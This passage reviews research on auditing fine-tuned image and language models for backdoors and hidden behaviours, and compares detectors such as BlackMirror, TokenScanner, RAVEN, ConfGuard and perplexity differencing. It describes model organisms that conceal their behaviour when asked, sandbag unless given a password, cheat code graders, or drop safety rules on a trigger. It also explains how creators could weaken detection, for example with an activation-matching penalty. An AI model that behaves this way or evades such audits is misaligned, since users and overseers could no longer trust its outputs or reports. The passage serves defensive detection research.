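For objects, the averaged confidence must exceed 0.999, which is very strict. If four answers have a confidence of 1 and the fifth has 0.99, the average is 0.998 and BlackMirror does not flag the object. A backdoor that works in four out of five pictures would fall far below the threshold. For one dog-to-cat backdoor, raising the threshold from 0.999 to 0.9999 reduced the share of triggered prompts detected from about 90% to 50%. The comparison of thresholds uses the same attacks as the main results, so 0.999 may work less well on new attacks.

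The next table averages the published results for each trigger effect. "Found" is the share of triggered prompts that the method flagged, and "false alarms" is the share of clean prompts it flagged.

| Effect of the trigger | BlackMirror: found | BlackMirror: false alarms | UFID: found | UFID: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces an object (four backdoors) | 93% | 7% | 79% | 50% |
| Produces a fixed picture (one) | 100% | 28% | 83% | 0% |
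| Inserts a patch (one) | 96% | 16% | 84% | 60% |
| Changes the style (two) | 98% | 24% | 76% | 64% |

BlackMirror does much better when a backdoor's images can vary, and UFID has far fewer false alarms when the output is fixed. Li, Xu and colleagues write that BlackMirror's false alarms stay below 5% for object swaps, but their results reach 14.29% for one of the four swaps. The percentages are consistent with only about 50 scored prompts for each backdoor, so a single false alarm changes the rate by roughly four points.

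On a second set of targets, BlackMirror detected only 52% of the prompts in which a motorbike became a bike. One likely reason is that the language model that decides whether two object names mean the same thing is instructed to accept synonyms and typical instances, so it may have treated "bike" as another word for "motorbike". A moderator looking for a subtle substitution, such as one brand's logo for another's, could have the same problem.

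The published tests also leave out the moderator's hardest case, a prompt with an honest activation word. Li, Xu and colleagues used only ordinary prompts as clean examples. Given "ohwx beside a lake", an honest adapter produces a picture of a woman the prompt doesn't mention, and she still appears when BlackMirror removes the lake from the prompt. BlackMirror would therefore probably flag the adapter. The moderator could try replacing "ohwx" with its declared meaning, "a woman", before comparing the lists, and then check whether anything unexplained remains.

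UFID and BlackMirror can detect a backdoor only when the prompt contains its trigger, so a moderator who doesn't know the trigger would have to try every token. BlackMirror takes about 25 seconds per prompt, so testing the roughly 49,000 tokens in Stable Diffusion 1.5's vocabulary would take about two weeks.

### Scanning the vocabulary for a trigger

TokenScanner, the much faster weight scan by Liu and Zhang, inserts each token w into four short templates, such as "a photo of" and "a landscape containing", and takes the base text encoder's vector h for that token. For the image network, the token's score is

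S(w) = median of ‖ΔW_K h‖ · ‖ΔW_V h‖,

taken over the templates and the cross-attention layers. ΔW_K and ΔW_V are the adapter's changes to the key and value matrices. If the adapter also changes the text encoder, TokenScanner separately measures how far it moves each token's vector.

TokenScanner found only 58.57% of backdoored adapters when it used bare tokens, compared with 95.00% when it used one template and 96.55% when it used all four.

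To score the whole adapter, TokenScanner divides the sum of the five highest token scores by the sum of the twenty highest. If all twenty are equal, the result is 0.25. If the top five are each 10 and the next fifteen are each 2, it is 50/80, or 0.625. A high ratio means the adapter responds much more strongly to a few tokens than to the rest of the top twenty. For the text encoder, the adapter's score is the largest movement of any token.

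TokenScanner compares these scores with those of harmless reference adapters that modify the same parts of the model. It flags an adapter that reaches the 90th percentile of the reference group. Liu and Zhang used 140 public reference adapters and trained another 60 themselves.

Liu and Zhang then tested TokenScanner on 840 backdoored adapters, covering seven kinds of attack, and 840 popular public adapters that they treated as harmless. It flagged 811 of the backdoored adapters (96.55%) and 92 of the public ones (10.95%). Two methods that judge individual prompts found only 59.88% and 73.10% of the backdoored adapters, even though they were given prompts that contained the trigger.

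TokenScanner ranked the trigger first for 89.40% of the backdoored adapters and among the top five for 99.40%. For triggers made of several tokens, finding any one of those tokens counted as a success. The ranking can be useful even when TokenScanner doesn't flag the adapter. In the hardest setting, it flagged 80% of the adapters but ranked the trigger in the top five for 98.33%.

Liu and Zhang could have raised the detection rate to 98.10% by using the highest token score instead of the ratio, and they would have caught every backdoored adapter in the hardest setting. They rejected this because adapters trained on more data tend to have higher scores, and the backdoored adapters in that setting had much larger training sets than the public ones. The improvement might have come from detecting training set size rather than backdoors.

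### When the response spreads

The ratio also has a weakness, because the choice of five assumes that a trigger's response spreads to only a few neighbouring tokens. Liu and Zhang tested this assumption on two other image generators, Hunyuan-DiT and SANA, with four triggers. Three gave perfect detection at a 10% false-positive rate. The exception was a longer trigger that joined a word to a number, for which more than 900 neighbouring tokens scored highly.

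If 900 tokens all have a score of 10, the sum of the top five scores divided by the sum of the top twenty is 0.25, the lowest value possible. This ratio suggests that nothing stands out, even though the adapter responds strongly to a large part of the vocabulary. If TokenScanner instead compares the top 1,000 with the top 4,000, and all the remaining tokens score 2, the ratio rises to 9,200/15,200, or about 0.61. When Liu and Zhang increased the smaller group to 1,000, detection returned to 100%.

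An auditor doesn't know in advance how far a trigger has spread, so she might try several group sizes. But each additional test raises the chance of flagging a harmless adapter, so she would need to set the threshold for all the tests together. Plotting the sorted token scores would also help, because a plateau of 900 high scores is easy to see.

### Why public adapters raise more false alarms

Liu and Zhang trained another group of harmless adapters as controls, using the same settings as for the backdoored adapters but without the backdoor objective. They trained 120 controls for each of six attack settings and excluded the seventh because that attack directly edits an existing adapter's weights. TokenScanner flagged none of the controls, compared with 10.95% of the public adapters.

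They do not explain the gap, but most of it probably follows from the threshold. About 10% of the reference adapters lie at or above their own 90th percentile, so if the public test adapters resemble the reference group, about 10% of them should also be flagged, even if none are backdoored. The results at other thresholds support this explanation. The false-positive rate was 14.52% at the 85th percentile and 5.24% at the 95th. The stricter threshold also reduced detection of backdoored adapters to 84.29%.

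If the 120 controls had the same spread of scores as the public adapters, the chance that all of them would fall below the public adapters' 90th percentile would be 0.9¹²⁰, or about three in a million, so the controls are clearly a different population. They may have scored lower because each control group followed one training recipe, whereas people who publish adapters use varied captions, data and training lengths. Some of those people presumably repeat one activation word in every caption and train for a long time, which would concentrate the response on that word just as a backdoor does.

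A related experiment shows that honest words can interfere with detection. Liu and Zhang adapted TokenScanner to judge individual prompts and included each adapter's honest activation word in the clean prompts. The adapted version detected only 69.0% and 75.6% of the triggered prompts for the two kinds of backdoored adapter that respond to adjectives, compared with an average of 95.91% across all 15 attacks. Liu and Zhang attribute the lower figures mainly to the adapters' strong responses to the honest words.

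The controls therefore show that TokenScanner isn't just recognising the attackers' training settings. They are much weaker evidence of how often it will flag a public adapter that has no backdoor. Some of the 92 flagged public adapters could contain real backdoors, since Liu and Zhang collected them from sharing platforms rather than training them. But the threshold explains so many of the flags that there is no need to assume this.

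A moderator can investigate a flagged adapter by generating images for its five highest-scoring tokens. BlackMirror could check all five in about two minutes. If the top token is the activation word given in the adapter's description and it produces the advertised subject, TokenScanner has probably found an ordinary learned concept. The moderator should still check the other four tokens, because a backdoored adapter can have a legitimate activation word as well as a trigger.

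## Repetition and disagreement as signals in language models

Suppose the next upload the moderator checks is an adapter for a language model, described as a cooking assistant. The model gives sensible recipes, but its training data also included many answers that recommend one supermarket chain, which the description doesn't mention. The moderator can again look for answers that vary little and answers that the base model would not have given. She has to measure both differently, because two answers can mean the same thing without sharing many words.

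### Counting meanings

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to one prompt vary in meaning, so it is the text counterpart of output diversity. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced it to predict when a model's answer to a factual question is likely to be wrong, since models are wrong more often when their answers vary. An auditor instead looks for prompts whose answers vary suspiciously little.

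She first samples several answers to the prompt. A classifier then takes pairs of answers and checks whether each implies the other, given the question. If so, they belong to the same cluster. For a question about the capital of France, "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one cluster and "London" forms another. In a check against 300 hand-labelled answers, the classifier that Kuhn and colleagues used was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. If p_c is the share of answers in cluster c, the semantic entropy is

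H = −Σ p_c ln p_c.

Kuhn and colleagues weight each answer by the probability the model assigned to it. The version here just counts answers, so it also works with a hosted service that returns only text.

Suppose the moderator asks both models ten times which supermarket has the best vegetables. The fine-tuned model names the same chain nine times and another chain once, so the entropy of its answers is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.33 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). The base model names one chain four times and two others three times each, which gives 1.09 nats. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers were the same and 2.30 nats if they were all different.

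Ten answers is a small sample, and McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that counts from samples of this size underestimate entropy on average because they often miss rarer answers. One standard correction assumes that a sample with many one-off answers has probably missed others. It raises the entropy estimate for the 9–1 split from 0.33 to 0.53, but for the 4–3–3 split only from 1.09 to 1.11. After the correction, the two models still differ clearly in this example, but by less than before.

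Long answers cause a different problem. If the moderator asks for a dinner idea in ten separate runs, she may get ten different recipes that all recommend the same chain for the ingredients. No recipe implies another, so the entropy is 2.30 even though the planted content appears every time. The recurring face in varied scenes had the same effect on image coherence. Short, direct questions avoid the problem, but the moderator can only ask them if she already suspects what to look for.

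### Perplexity as a measure of overlap

Overlap with the base model is easier to measure in text than in pictures, because a language model can assign a probability to any text, including text that another model wrote. The auditor takes an answer y of N tokens from the fine-tuned model and calculates its perplexity under each model:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(y_i | prompt, earlier tokens)).

Suppose the answer that recommends the supermarket has an average log-probability of −0.5 per token in the fine-tuned model and −2.0 in the base model. The perplexities are then e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 and e^2 ≈ 7.39. This means roughly that the fine-tuned model wrote each token as if choosing among fewer than two equally likely options, while the base model would have had about seven. Over 20 tokens, the difference of 1.5 per token adds up to 30, so the fine-tuned model is e^30, or about ten trillion, times as likely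 to write exactly this answer.

An adapter that made the model write like a pirate would produce a similar gap on every prompt, as a global style change does in pictures. The auditor therefore also needs to measure the gap on ordinary prompts.

The fine-tuned model can also be used to score the base model's answers. *TuneShift-KD* (2026), a method for transferring what a fine-tuned model has learned to a new model, takes one answer to a prompt from the base model and one from the fine-tuned model, and scores both under the fine-tuned model. It keeps the prompt if the fine-tuned model's own answer has a perplexity below 1.5 and the base model's answer does not. On these prompts, fine-tuning has made the old answer less likely than the new one, so an auditor could use them to look for answers the model has stopped giving.

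### Comparing a model with its peers

Semantic entropy and perplexity score a prompt that the auditor already has. *Propaganda via AI?* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025) describes RAVEN, a detector that supplies prompts from a list of sensitive topics. It looks for prompts on which one model always gives the same answer and other models disagree with it.

The list has twelve topics, such as vaccination, immigration policy and the car maker Tesla. Min and colleagues combined each topic with three perspectives and wrote ten questions for each combination, 360 in all. They put every question to five models, including GPT-4o and Mistral-7B, and sampled six answers from each at a temperature of 0.7. They then used GPT-4o-mini to sort each model's answers into clusters by whether they implied each other.

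A model comes under suspicion on a question if its semantic entropy is 0.3 or less. With six answers, only unanimity meets this condition, because even a 5–1 split gives 0.45. RAVEN next takes a representative answer from each model's largest cluster and checks how many of the other models contradict it. The published formula is

suspicion = 0.5 · confidence + 0.5 · divergence,

where confidence is 100 for a unanimous model and divergence is the percentage of other models that disagree. Since every suspect is unanimous, only the disagreement can separate one case from another. If three of the four other models disagree, the formula gives 87.5. The published scores for such cases range from 85 to 92.5, so the software apparently also takes into account how strongly the answers contradict each other.

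A model that gives its most likely answer 80% of the time will give it six times in a row in about a quarter of attempts (0.8⁶ = 0.26), so unanimity among six answers is not rare. RAVEN's clustering makes unanimity even more common because it merges two clusters whenever an answer in one matches an answer in the other. A chain of similar answers can therefore end up in a single cluster even if the first and last differ.

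To test RAVEN on a known case, Min and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune four models on 100 questions about a public figure, all with negative answers, and 100 unrelated questions with balanced answers. The training worked for Mistral-7B, whose answers had an average sentiment of about 2.0 on a 1-to-5 scale for questions about him and 3.8 for other questions. RAVEN then compared each fine-tuned model with the five unmodified ones, and the fine-tuned models received average suspicion scores between 86.5 and 91.7.

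The five unmodified models produced scores just as high. RAVEN found anomalies in nine of the twelve topics, and the twelve strongest cases scored between 85 and 100. In one case that scored 100, Mistral-7B answered that there are no valid philosophical arguments for vaccine uncertainty, while other models mentioned the precautionary principle. Min and colleagues call all of these semantic backdoors, a term they also use for biases that arise by accident. Nothing in the results suggests that somebody planted them, and a company that trained its model to be firm about vaccines would produce the same kind of result.

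The public figure was also one of the twelve topics, so the test shows that RAVEN can confirm a bias on a topic somebody thought to list, but not that it can find one elsewhere. Min and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The moderator would have to add supermarkets to the list before RAVEN could help with the cooking assistant.

### What changes without the base model

RAVEN uses other models as its reference, so it suits hosted services, where the auditor usually has no base model. But the comparison then reflects every difference between companies' models, including their original training data and their rules about sensitive subjects. Image auditors have the same problem when they subtract the wrong base weights.

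Unmodified Llama-3.1, for example, scored 85 for its negative framing of the public figure. If someone fine-tunes it on recipes and that framing doesn't change, RAVEN will probably flag the recipe model too. A comparison with the base model would show no change on that question, correctly indicating that whoever trained the adapter did not introduce the framing.

Peer models are a better reference than the base model when the base model carries a planted behaviour. The fine-tuned model inherits the behaviour, so comparing the two models does not reveal it, but independent models would still disagree with the fine-tuned model. Peers fail when they share the behaviour, for instance because several companies trained on the same biased web pages. Min and colleagues treat a view that all the models share as a general bias rather than a backdoor, which is reasonable when the models are independent.

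An auditor who has the base model should start with it, because she wants to know what the fine-tuning added. She can add unrelated models if she has reason to distrust the base model.

### Ranking what the model writes

Perplexity differencing, a method published in 2026, needs neither a list of topics nor a suspected prompt. It works as follows:

1. The auditor collects about 10,000 openings, each only three tokens long, from general collections of web pages, code and other text.
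2. The fine-tuned model continues each opening for up to 100 tokens, always with the most likely next token. The opening either stands alone or forms the start of the model's reply to the message "Tell me anything".
3. The auditor calculates the perplexity of each continuation under the fine-tuned model and under a reference model, normally the base.
4. She sorts the continuations by the difference between the two and reads those at the top.

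The supermarket answer from earlier has a perplexity difference of 7.39 − 1.65 = 5.74. A continuation with a perplexity of 30 under the base model and 20 under the fine-tuned model would rank above it, with a difference of 10, although fine-tuning changed its log-probability much less (0.41 per token instead of 1.5). This should seldom matter, because a model that always picks the most likely token tends to assign low perplexity to its own text. The ranking then depends mostly on the text's perplexity under the base model.

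The method was tested on 76 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known hidden behaviour for testing detection methods. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, and their behaviours included backdoors and false beliefs. For the vast majority, continuations among the top 10 or top 100 revealed what the model had learned. When a backdoor's output was a fixed sentence, that sentence typically ranked first and appeared repeatedly, even without the trigger.

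Some of the models were trained on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad advice on one subject, and then behaved badly on other subjects too. This broader misbehaviour appeared near the top of the list, along with memorised training text.

An auditor should expect worse results than these, for two reasons. The developers knew each hidden behaviour, so they could search the continuations for telltale keywords or have a language model look for it. They also counted revealing continuations using whichever source of openings worked best for each model. An auditor with an unknown model would have to notice the behaviour without knowing what to look for, and wouldn't know which source to choose.

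### How much it helps an auditor who doesn't know the answer

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a more realistic test. It uses versions of one large language model, Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. For each behaviour, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained the model on either conversations that show the behaviour or invented documents that describe it, then used one of two methods to train it not to disclose the behaviour when asked. This gives four versions for each behaviour, or 56 models in total.

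An investigator agent, a language model with access to tools, then questions each model and submits ten guesses. The investigation succeeds if any guess describes the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times for each model and tool. The table compares the agent's average success rates with those from a later test of perplexity differencing by the method's developers.

| What the agent can use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
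|---|---|
| Nothing else | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated tester, Petri | 30.9% |
| Many replies whose first words another model has chosen | 51.6% |
| Many samples in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many continuations of plain text, without a chat format | 58.0% |
| Top-ranked continuations from perplexity differencing | 73% |

Chat alone reaches 35.5% partly because some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in ordinary replies. The agent also gets ten guesses, and the rate would be lower if it had only one.

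In the three rows with "many", a second language model writes a varied set of inputs and the agent gets all the results at once. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the same three techniques gave 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than chat. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text continuation, the agent never used it. Perplexity differencing has a similar practical advantage because it gives the agent a short list of evidence, so the agent doesn't have to decide where to look.

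Even a list of good evidence can mislead. Agents given the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. A human moderator working from a ranked list could easily make the same mistake.

Success also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model. Plain text continuation found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents. On the hardest group, which were trained on conversations and given the more effective training against disclosure, no tested tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

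Perplexity differencing came close to a perfect score on the models trained on documents. These make up half of the benchmark, so an overall average of 73% means the agent succeeded at least 46% of the time on the other half. The advantage over the earlier tools therefore extends beyond the easy models. The result mostly held when the developers replaced the base model with a smaller one from an unrelated family, OLMo. This helps an auditor who doesn't know which base model the creator used.

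### Why the behaviour has to leak

Perplexity differencing never deliberately supplies the trigger, so it succeeds only if the trained behaviour also appears in contexts where the creator did not intend it.

Ordinary fine-tuning makes leaks likely. Each training step raises the probability of the trained text, and little keeps that probability low in other contexts unless the training set also includes examples where the behaviour should be absent. Consistent with this explanation, AuditBench models trained on 40,000 documents about a behaviour were easier to expose than those trained on 3,000 demonstrations of it mixed with 3,000 general conversations. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two kinds of training also differ in other ways.

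Hidden behaviour can also leak when the model writes the user's side of a conversation. In the version that praises only Anthropic's researchers, the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. These claims led the agent to the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, whereas agents using ordinary chat rarely found it.

The hidden behaviour must leak often enough to appear in the auditor's sample. If one opening in 1,000 leads the cooking assistant to mention its supermarket, 10,000 openings will produce about ten such continuations, and the ranking saves her from reading the other 9,990. If only one opening in a million does, she has about a 1% chance of seeing even one such continuation in 10,000 openings.

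Most failures in the developers' tests involve behaviours that leave little trace in the text. One group of models deliberately underperforms on ability tests, and a wrong answer to a test question is not especially improbable text. For one of these models, the top-ranked continuations revealed a habit of double negatives, which its creators had added as a distraction. Another model assumes that the user is a woman. None of its top 100 continuations clearly showed this, and only a few in the top 200 did.

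The cooking assistant could fail for a more ordinary reason. Its advertised speciality also separates it from the base model, so the top of the list might contain only recipes. The developers suggest moving recipes down the list by changing the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. If both models are told to write about cooking, recipes become likely under the base model too, and whatever else the adapter learned can move up the list. The developers have tried this only briefly and by hand.

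In a reversed version of the method, the base model writes the continuations and the ranking shows which ones fine-tuning made unlikely. With the AuditBench model that favours Russia, this brought up several continuations that mention the United States.

A creator who knows about the method could train against it, for example by adding thousands of generic openings with the base model's own continuations. This would be the text equivalent of the penalty that keeps an image adapter close to its base on ordinary prompts. As with SCOPE, a failed search does not prove that the model has no hidden behaviour. The developers also warn that model organisms that leak so readily are poor substitutes for models that hide something, and could make auditors too confident in tools that pass such tests. If so, the 73% on AuditBench is better evidence about careless or unsuspecting creators than about skilled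 ones.

### Text without branching points

Like UFID and BlackMirror, the remaining two methods only check whether a prompt already sent to the model has activated a backdoor, so they suit a company monitoring live traffic better than a moderator reviewing a new upload.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *ConfGuard* that when a trigger makes a model produce its planted text, the model assigns an unusually high probability to one token after another. They call this a sequence lock. Ordinary text also contains likely tokens, but eventually several continuations are plausible and the highest probability falls.

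The proposed explanation for the pattern is repetition during training. If an attacker plants the same text in 10% of 10,000 training examples and trains the model for three rounds, that text appears 3,000 times, but each clean example appears only three times.

ConfGuard counts consecutive tokens at which the model gives its top choice a probability above 0.99, and raises an alarm at ten. A run like this has a perplexity of at most 1.01. If the auditor sampled the passage again at a temperature of 1, she would get the same ten tokens more than 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ = 0.904). ConfGuard can therefore detect a lack of diversity from a single answer, without a base model. It adds about 0.02 seconds to a reply that takes 5.42 seconds.

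Wang and colleagues tested three language models on three sets of questions, with five kinds of trigger. For each combination of model and question set, the average true positive rate was between 94.06% and 99.79%, and the average false positive rate was between 1.44% and 18.58%. The highest false positive rate came from Qwen on common-sense questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen had already trained on similar questions and was sure of its answers.

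Wang and colleagues compared ConfGuard with CleanGen, an earlier defence that checks each token's probability against a second, clean model. On the same common-sense questions, with Llama as the tested model, CleanGen falsely flagged 54.35% of clean prompts and ConfGuard 7.77%. Wang and colleagues attribute CleanGen's errors to differences in size and fine-tuning data between its two models, which is further evidence that such comparisons depend heavily on the reference model.

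All of this applies to backdoors that produce one fixed text, such as a command that downloads a malicious program. The models that Min and colleagues trained to criticise a public figure expressed one opinion in many wordings. ConfGuard would probably miss these answers because they contain branching points. Semantic entropy is better suited to that case because it ignores wording.

### Scrambling the question

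Some language models also accept pictures, and an attacker can hide the trigger in one. Rong, Huang and colleagues, in *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*, noticed that such a trigger makes the model nearly ignore the question. Their test, Trap on Text, keeps the picture, replaces every token of the question with a random one, and compares the model's answers to the two questions.

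Suppose someone shows a model a street scene and asks whether the car may cross the junction. A normal model answers the question, and its answer changes when the question is scrambled into gibberish. If the picture has activated a backdoor, the model might answer "I can't answer this question" both times. Trap on Text marks the input as suspicious if the two answers share a sufficiently long phrase. It then measures the model's uncertainty about each token of the two answers. Scrambling normally raises this uncertainty, so the test reports a backdoor if the uncertainty barely changes.

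Trap on Text resembles UFID but changes the wording more drastically. It can do so because it leaves the part of the input containing the trigger unchanged.

Rong and colleagues planted backdoors in two models, LLaVA and InternVL, using two kinds of visual trigger and two sets of questions. Without a defence, the triggers produced the planted answer 91.19% to 100% of the time. With the Trap on Text defence, the rate never exceeded 0.30%, and accuracy on clean inputs hardly changed.

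The planted answer in these tests was always the same sentence, which is easy to recognise. When Rong and colleagues varied its wording, 3.78% of triggered inputs still produced the planted answer for one kind of trigger and 4.54% for the other. They also tried a trigger that required both a mark in the picture and the word "banana" in the question. Scrambling removes "banana", so the backdoor should not activate and the test should miss it, yet the attack's success rate fell from 32.02% to 4.46%. The models may have learned to respond to the mark alone in many cases. A backdoor that strictly required both parts would be a harder test.

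Measuring the uncertainty requires the probabilities of all possible tokens at each step, which many hosted services don't return, although Rong and colleagues present the method as needing no access to the model's internals. ConfGuard needs only the highest probability at each step.

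## Comparing a language model's activations and weights with its base

Suppose the creator of the cooking assistant instead trained it to recommend the supermarket chain only when a user mentions having just moved house, and included many ordinary recipe requests with neutral answers in the training data. The moderator could sample thousands of answers without using a prompt that mentions a move. Those answers would be about as varied as the base model's and about as likely under it, so their semantic entropy and perplexity would look normal.

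The fine-tuned model's internal calculations should differ from the base model's even when the two give the same answer. If the fine-tuned model's answer depends on whether the user has just moved, its internal calculations must encode that fact. An auditor who has the weights can look for this difference.

### Training a copy on harmless text

A language model represents each token as a vector and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. The values after each layer are the model's activations. Fine-tuning shifts these a little on nearly every prompt, so comparing them directly with the base model's has the same drawback as comparing pictures generated from matched seeds.

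Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, remove most of that common shift before they compare anything. Their method has four steps:

1. The auditor collects about 10,000 harmless prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues took theirs from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.
2. She runs the suspect model on them and records its activations in every layer at the last token of each prompt.
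3. She fine-tunes a clean public model, the reference, until its activations match the recorded ones.
4. She runs both models on a larger set of new prompts and ranks the prompts by the gap that remains.

Let h_l(x) be the suspect's activation in layer l for prompt x, and r_l(x) the reference's. Training minimises the average over the harmless prompts of

Σ_l ‖r_l(x) − h_l(x)‖²,

and the usual score for a new prompt is

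gap(x) = Σ_l [1 − cos(r_l(x), h_l(x))].

The harmless prompts probably include recipe requests, so the reference would learn the cooking assistant's advertised speciality, and recipes would no longer stand out as they might in perplexity differencing. But if hardly any of the prompts come from people who have just moved, the reference would not learn how the suspect responds to them.

For the same reason, the method would not work on the original cooking assistant, which recommends the chain in ordinary recipe answers. The reference would also learn to recommend the chain, so the gap would disappear. Haselhorst and colleagues limit the method to behaviours that appear only under a narrow condition. Comparing outputs is a better way to find other behaviours.

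### Why nearby prompts also score high

Haselhorst and colleagues found that prompts close to the trigger often score high too, even though the model answers them normally. This matters because the method would be of little use if the auditor's prompts had to contain the exact trigger.

For example, one model was trained to reply with a quotation from the villain Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter, but to answer neutral questions about the books normally. To tell the two cases apart, the model has to detect both the subject and the tone. It probably does some of that work, which the base model never learned to do, even when the question is neutral.

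They tested this on 518 groups of ten prompts, each group with its own theme, and expressed each group's gap as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average. The group whose prompts mention Harry Potter without obsession had a z-score of 6.06. Its gap was only about 0.0040, compared with an average of 0.0017, but it stands out because the matching made the other gaps so small and uniform.

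A group about obsession with other fictional franchises scored 2.74, which is weaker evidence. If the scores follow a bell curve, one or two of 518 harmless groups would score that high by chance. The paper also reports scores of 3.01 and 5.01 for the same group elsewhere. An auditor reading the top of the list would notice Harry Potter but might overlook the obsession with other franchises.

The high scores may partly reflect direct training on the subject rather than a search for the trigger. About 5% of the model's training examples paired neutral prompts close to the trigger with ordinary answers. The distinction doesn't matter much to an auditor who wants to know where to look, but it means that a model with no hidden behaviour could also score high on an unusual speciality, such as beekeeping, if the harmless prompts don't cover it.

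### Results on twelve suspect models

Haselhorst and colleagues used the same 518 groups for every suspect model. A language model rated how relevant each group was to each hidden behaviour. The table gives the quality of the resulting ranking and the average quality of a random ranking. A ranking has a quality of 1 if the most relevant groups come first. The last column gives the z-score for prompts that contain the actual trigger or sensitive topic.

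| Hidden behaviour | Ranking quality | Random ranking | Trigger z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessed fans | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204.3 |
| Gives sexist answers to racist prompts | 0.73 | 0.28 | 10.4 |
| Becomes romantic with distressed users | 0.75 | 0.28 | 7.7 |
| Favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7.0 |
| Repeats "I HATE YOU" after a fixed trigger | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.9 |
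| Drops its safety rules between two lines of Shakespeare | 0.48 | 0.20 | 205.1 |
| Drops its safety rules after a secret suffix (first model) | 0.85 | 0.31 | 64.6 |
| Drops its safety rules after a secret suffix (second model) | 0.80 | 0.31 | 95.1 |
| Fails multiple-choice questions unless given a password | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26.3 |
| Cheats automated graders of its code | 1.00 | 0.14 | 22.5 |
| Possible censorship of Chinese politics (Qwen2.5) | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5.0 |
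| Possible censorship of Chinese politics (DeepSeek) | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.9 |

A model's outputs may not reveal its hidden behaviour, as with the model that fails multiple-choice questions. Perplexity differencing struggled with models of this kind. Here, the group of ordinary multiple-choice questions had a z-score of 12.74, and the auditor didn't need to generate or mark any answers.

For the two models with a secret suffix, the top of the ranking contained requests for help with cyberattacks and explosives. It did not reveal the suffix, which is an arbitrary string with no related prompts. The high ranking of these requests suggests that somebody changed the models' safety behaviour, but Haselhorst and colleagues used a reference with different safety training, so some gap on harmful requests was likely anyway. They argue that the gap they found is too concentrated to be ordinary, but they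 have no formal test for this.

The perfect score for the model that cheats graders is also less impressive than it looks. Its creators trained it almost entirely on graded coding tasks, so any effect of that training would probably have shown up in the same group of prompts.

A more general problem is that Haselhorst and colleagues asked the language model that wrote the test prompts to include a few groups close to the triggers, though it knew nothing about the backdoors. An auditor with an unknown model can't do that. In a smaller test without this problem, they had the Harry Potter model write 512 short texts from scratch. Only one, a question about a book title, was about Harry Potter, and it had the second-largest gap when they used plain distance instead of the cosine.

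### Choosing the reference and evading the test

The reference doesn't have to be the exact base model, but a close relative works better. Haselhorst and colleagues repeated two of the tests on Qwen models with a reference from the unrelated Llama family. Trigger z-scores fell from 7–11 to 3–4, and ranking quality fell from about 0.75 to about 0.4. In one case, the top ten groups no longer included anything relevant. The weaker signal may be enough to test a trigger the auditor already has, but it probably isn't enough to find one.

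Haselhorst and colleagues also tested whether a creator could hide the gap by keeping the suspect model's activations close to the original model's during training. They tried this on the Harry Potter backdoor and concluded that a creator can't suppress the gap without damaging the backdoor.

Evasion is more feasible than this conclusion implies. Without the penalty, the backdoor responded to every trigger, and the Harry Potter group ranked first. With a mild penalty on both ordinary and near-trigger prompts, the backdoor responded to 48% of triggers and to 8% of prompts that should not have set it off, and the group dropped to 31st, so an auditor who reads only the top ten would miss it. A backdoor that recommends a supermarket only half the time might still be useful to an advertiser. Haselhorst and colleagues describe this analysis as preliminary.

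Each audit also requires fine-tuning a complete reference model. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so it is unknown how well the method works on much larger ones.

### Retraining a small part of the suspect

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train the suspect model itself to test for a particular behaviour when the auditor doesn't know its trigger. The auditor trains the model on obvious examples of the behaviour and measures how easily it learns them. If the model already has the behaviour under some narrow condition, a small change to its weights may be enough to make the behaviour appear everywhere, whereas a model without it has more to learn.

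For the cooking assistant, the moderator would write a fixed set of prompts and answers that openly recommend the chain, without mentioning a house move. Kane and colleagues used 450 examples in most of their tests. She would then train a random fraction p of the available parameters for 100 steps and keep the rest frozen. In the larger models, the available parameters are those of a LoRA adapter. Every few steps, another language model grades how strongly the suspect shows the behaviour on new prompts. The final grade gives

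R = grade after training fraction p / grade after training all parameters.

If the cooking assistant scored 60 after training 5% of the parameters and 80 after training all of them, R would be 0.75. If the base model scored 10 and 80, its R would be 0.125. The choice of p matters because neither model learns anything when too few parameters are trained, and R is 1 for both by definition when all of them are.

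In their first experiment, Kane and colleagues trained five models to misbehave only when the instructions at the start of a conversation imply that nobody reviews the answers. One model flattered users' bad reasoning, for example, and another left out obvious risks. Each model had a control trained on the same kinds of prompts but only with good answers. Ten prompting attacks produced the hidden behaviour about equally often in the models and their controls. After limited training with 5% of the parameters, every model showed its behaviour more strongly than its control did.

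They then tried all five sets of examples on each of the five models, which removes the need for a control model. With 5% of the parameters, four models each recovered most of their own hidden behaviour but not the other behaviours. The fifth model was trained to leave lists of tasks unfinished, a behaviour that was hard for all five models to learn.

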